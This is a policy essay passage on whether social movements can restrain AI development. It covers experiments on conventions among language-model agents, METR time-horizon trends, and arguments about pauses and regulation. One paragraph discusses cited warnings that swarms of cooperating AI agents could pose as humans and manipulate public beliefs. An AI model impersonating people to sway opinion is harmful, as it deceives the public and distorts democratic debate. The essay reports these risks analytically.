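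Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied norms among language models by replacing the people in the naming game with copies of a model. Most groups had 24 agents, each with a record of its last five rounds. The software paired agents at random, and both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter or lost 50 if they did not. Groups of each of the four models settled on a shared letter, although no agent had been told it was in a group.

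The researchers then started groups in which everyone already used one of two letters, Q or M, and added committed agents that always gave the other. The share of committed agents needed to make a group switch ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. A single committed agent was enough among 48 copies of Llama 3, but with Llama 2 it took a majority, 16 of 24. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

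The range is so wide because groups of these models leaned towards M. An agent with no memory chose each letter about half the time, so the bias appeared only after agents had played one another. After two failed matches, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 55% of the time if it had tried Q first and 85% of the time if it had tried M first. Those two histories are the same with the letters swapped, so without a bias the two figures would add up to 100%, not 140%.

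If people and companies come to take advice from copies of a few models, a slight bias of this kind could matter more than any committed minority. It could favour caution as easily as racing. But the experiment used letters of the alphabet and models that are now old, and it included no people. Ashery and colleagues showed that groups of AI agents can tip, but how much such groups would influence a human society remains unknown.

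Someone who controlled thousands of convincing false accounts could cheaply make them pose as a committed minority. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that swarms of cooperating AI agents could imitate human social behaviour and manipulate beliefs across whole populations. They describe the threat as emerging and allow that its eventual effect is still open. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) discusses the risks for Africa. No one appears to have measured a swarm changing a social norm.

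Fake accounts could hinder restraint even if they persuaded nobody. A cascade depends on people believing that others have changed their minds, and anyone who suspects that a surge of online support comes from machines will give it little weight. Campaigners would have to rely on signals that are hard to fake, such as crowds in the street or the signatures of named employees.

### Ten doublings in three years

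Even if dependence grew slowly, AI might become dangerous before a social change had time to spread. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double 10 times during a social change that took three years, and about 33 times during one that took ten.

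| Change | Time it took | Doublings in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| The Leipzig protests, once they grew | About 6 weeks | 0.4 |
| The nuclear freeze, from pamphlet to House majority | 3 years | 10 |
| The ozone treaty, from the discovery of the hole to entry into force | 3 years 8 months | 12 |
| Solidarity in Poland, from strike to government | 9 years | 30 |
| Electric cars in Britain, from early laws to rapid growth | More than 15 years | More than 50 |
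| The end of footbinding in Tinghsien | About 20 years | 67 |

Public models already reach a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the trend continued, that horizon would double ten times within three years, growing about 1,000-fold to almost 14 years of full-time human work. After 33 doublings, in about a decade, it would be more than 100 million years of work, which has no useful meaning. The trend is worth taking seriously for the next year or two, but not as a forecast for the next decade.

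A doubling of the time horizon also does not double the danger or the reward for racing. If each doubling raised the critical share, c, by three percentage points, ten doublings would take it from 30% to 60%. If each raised it by half a point, ten would take it only to 35%. Nobody has measured how c changes with the time horizon, and nobody can turn METR's figure into a deadline without knowing that.

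The pace looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months.

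Individual measurements are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for one model, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that range covers 13 months of progress. Cotra's January forecast, a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, was still too cautious.

The larger doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's results with data OpenAI and Google released on their own AI use. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Naam's data cover a few months and leave out Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead,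 so they don't settle the question.

Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures, but cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Persuading a government, running a company and planning an attack all involve many such tasks.

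The doubling time could also shorten. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the speed-up to be about twofold. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but still thinks runaway acceleration is far from inevitable, because a shortage of computing power for experiments may slow it.

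Social change can outpace AI development mainly when the slow part of the change is already over. The six weeks of protests in Leipzig followed decades of discontent and a change of policy in Moscow. A campaign that begins with a pamphlet today will probably finish too late if powerful AI arrives in two or three years. Governments could act within weeks of an accident if treaty texts and inspection methods were ready, and people can prepare these before a majority supports using them.

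### When a halt may be hard to undo

Some people fear the opposite kind of lock-in, in which people who stop now, intending to resume, may find that they can't. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI investment depends on momentum and that investors are easily scared off. A pause therefore "probably equals an AI winter", a long collapse in funding and interest. In the writer's view, only steady improvements in chips would then move the field forward.

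This undermines the assumption that c can only grow. It also suggests a reinforcing loop that would help restraint, in which one company's pause makes investors doubt the whole industry and leaves its rivals with less money to race. The loop would fail if investors moved their money to a company that carried on. Which of these would happen matters to anyone planning a pause, and the share prices of OpenAI's rivals during its pause in September 2026 might provide evidence.

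The essay argues that never building superintelligence would be morally worse than a moderate risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence could prevent every death, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million preventable deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A 50-year delay would have to cut the risk by more than 37.5 points. This rough calculation is generous to superintelligence, which might not prevent every death at once, and it ignores the future generations who would never live if humanity went extinct. Even so, it shows why someone could accept a short halt but strongly oppose a permanent one.

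In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace argues that a halt to AI development is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Bans on human cloning and on editing the genes of future children are counterexamples that many countries have kept for decades, but neither technology promises to make a country rich or its army stronger.

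Cheaper chips would also make a long halt harder to maintain. If chip performance per dollar doubled every two years, the same budget would buy ten times as much computing in under seven years. Engineers would meanwhile improve their methods through small experiments. A ban would have to become stricter to have the same effect, so without constant enforcement it seems more likely to erode than to last forever.

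A company can also design a pause so that it is easy to end. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving describes one company stopping its most advanced training and resuming if its rivals do not follow. During the pause its researchers would work on safety or on products, so the company would keep its staff and much of its income. This answers a good part of wolajacy's objection. But being easy to end also makes the pause a weaker signal, because rivals who expect it to end soon may wait. Irving also admits that companies rarely base large decisions on ambiguous evidence about how others are responding.

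A sudden swing could lock in bad rules even if development continued. Legislators who act within weeks of a disaster will probably regulate the kind of system that caused it. Suppose they cap the computing power used in training, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. In a little over three years, a model just over the cap today could be trained with a tenth of the permitted amount. The cap would restrict less each year even if the law stayed the same. Other rules could be too strict for too long, and companies that had learned to comply with them might lobby to keep them in order to shut out newcomers.

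The Montreal Protocol dealt with part of this problem by letting members tighten its limits without a new treaty. An expiry date would help with rules that are too strict, but it could end a good rule just as the reward for breaking it was greatest. Grace considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule compared with the harm from too little. That is reasonable if the regulation reduces the danger, but a badly drafted law might only move development to less careful companies or countries.

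### Calling it too late too early

People who wrongly believe that the chance for restraint has gone have little reason to work for it, and their belief can come true as a result. Developers who expect each other to race will race too, even if all of them would gain from restraint, and afterwards their behaviour will look like proof that nobody could have stopped them. Alarming forecasts can have this effect even when the forecasters want a slowdown.

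Claims about a last chance come from both sides. Campaigners for a pause want one before AI becomes too entrenched, while wolajacy thinks this may be the best chance anyone will ever have to build superintelligence. Both sides have an interest in persuading people that the decision cannot wait. If a deadline passes without the predicted lock-in, people may take the next warning less seriously.

Companies' losses from actual pauses would be a better guide than these forecasts. If a company that stops training for a month in 2027 loses many more customers, employees and investors than OpenAI lost in 2026, the incentive to race is probably growing. If it loses fewer, or if its rivals respond by stopping too, restraint is becoming easier even as AI use grows. Companies already have most of the figures for this comparison, and the outside evaluators they are now admitting could ask to see them.
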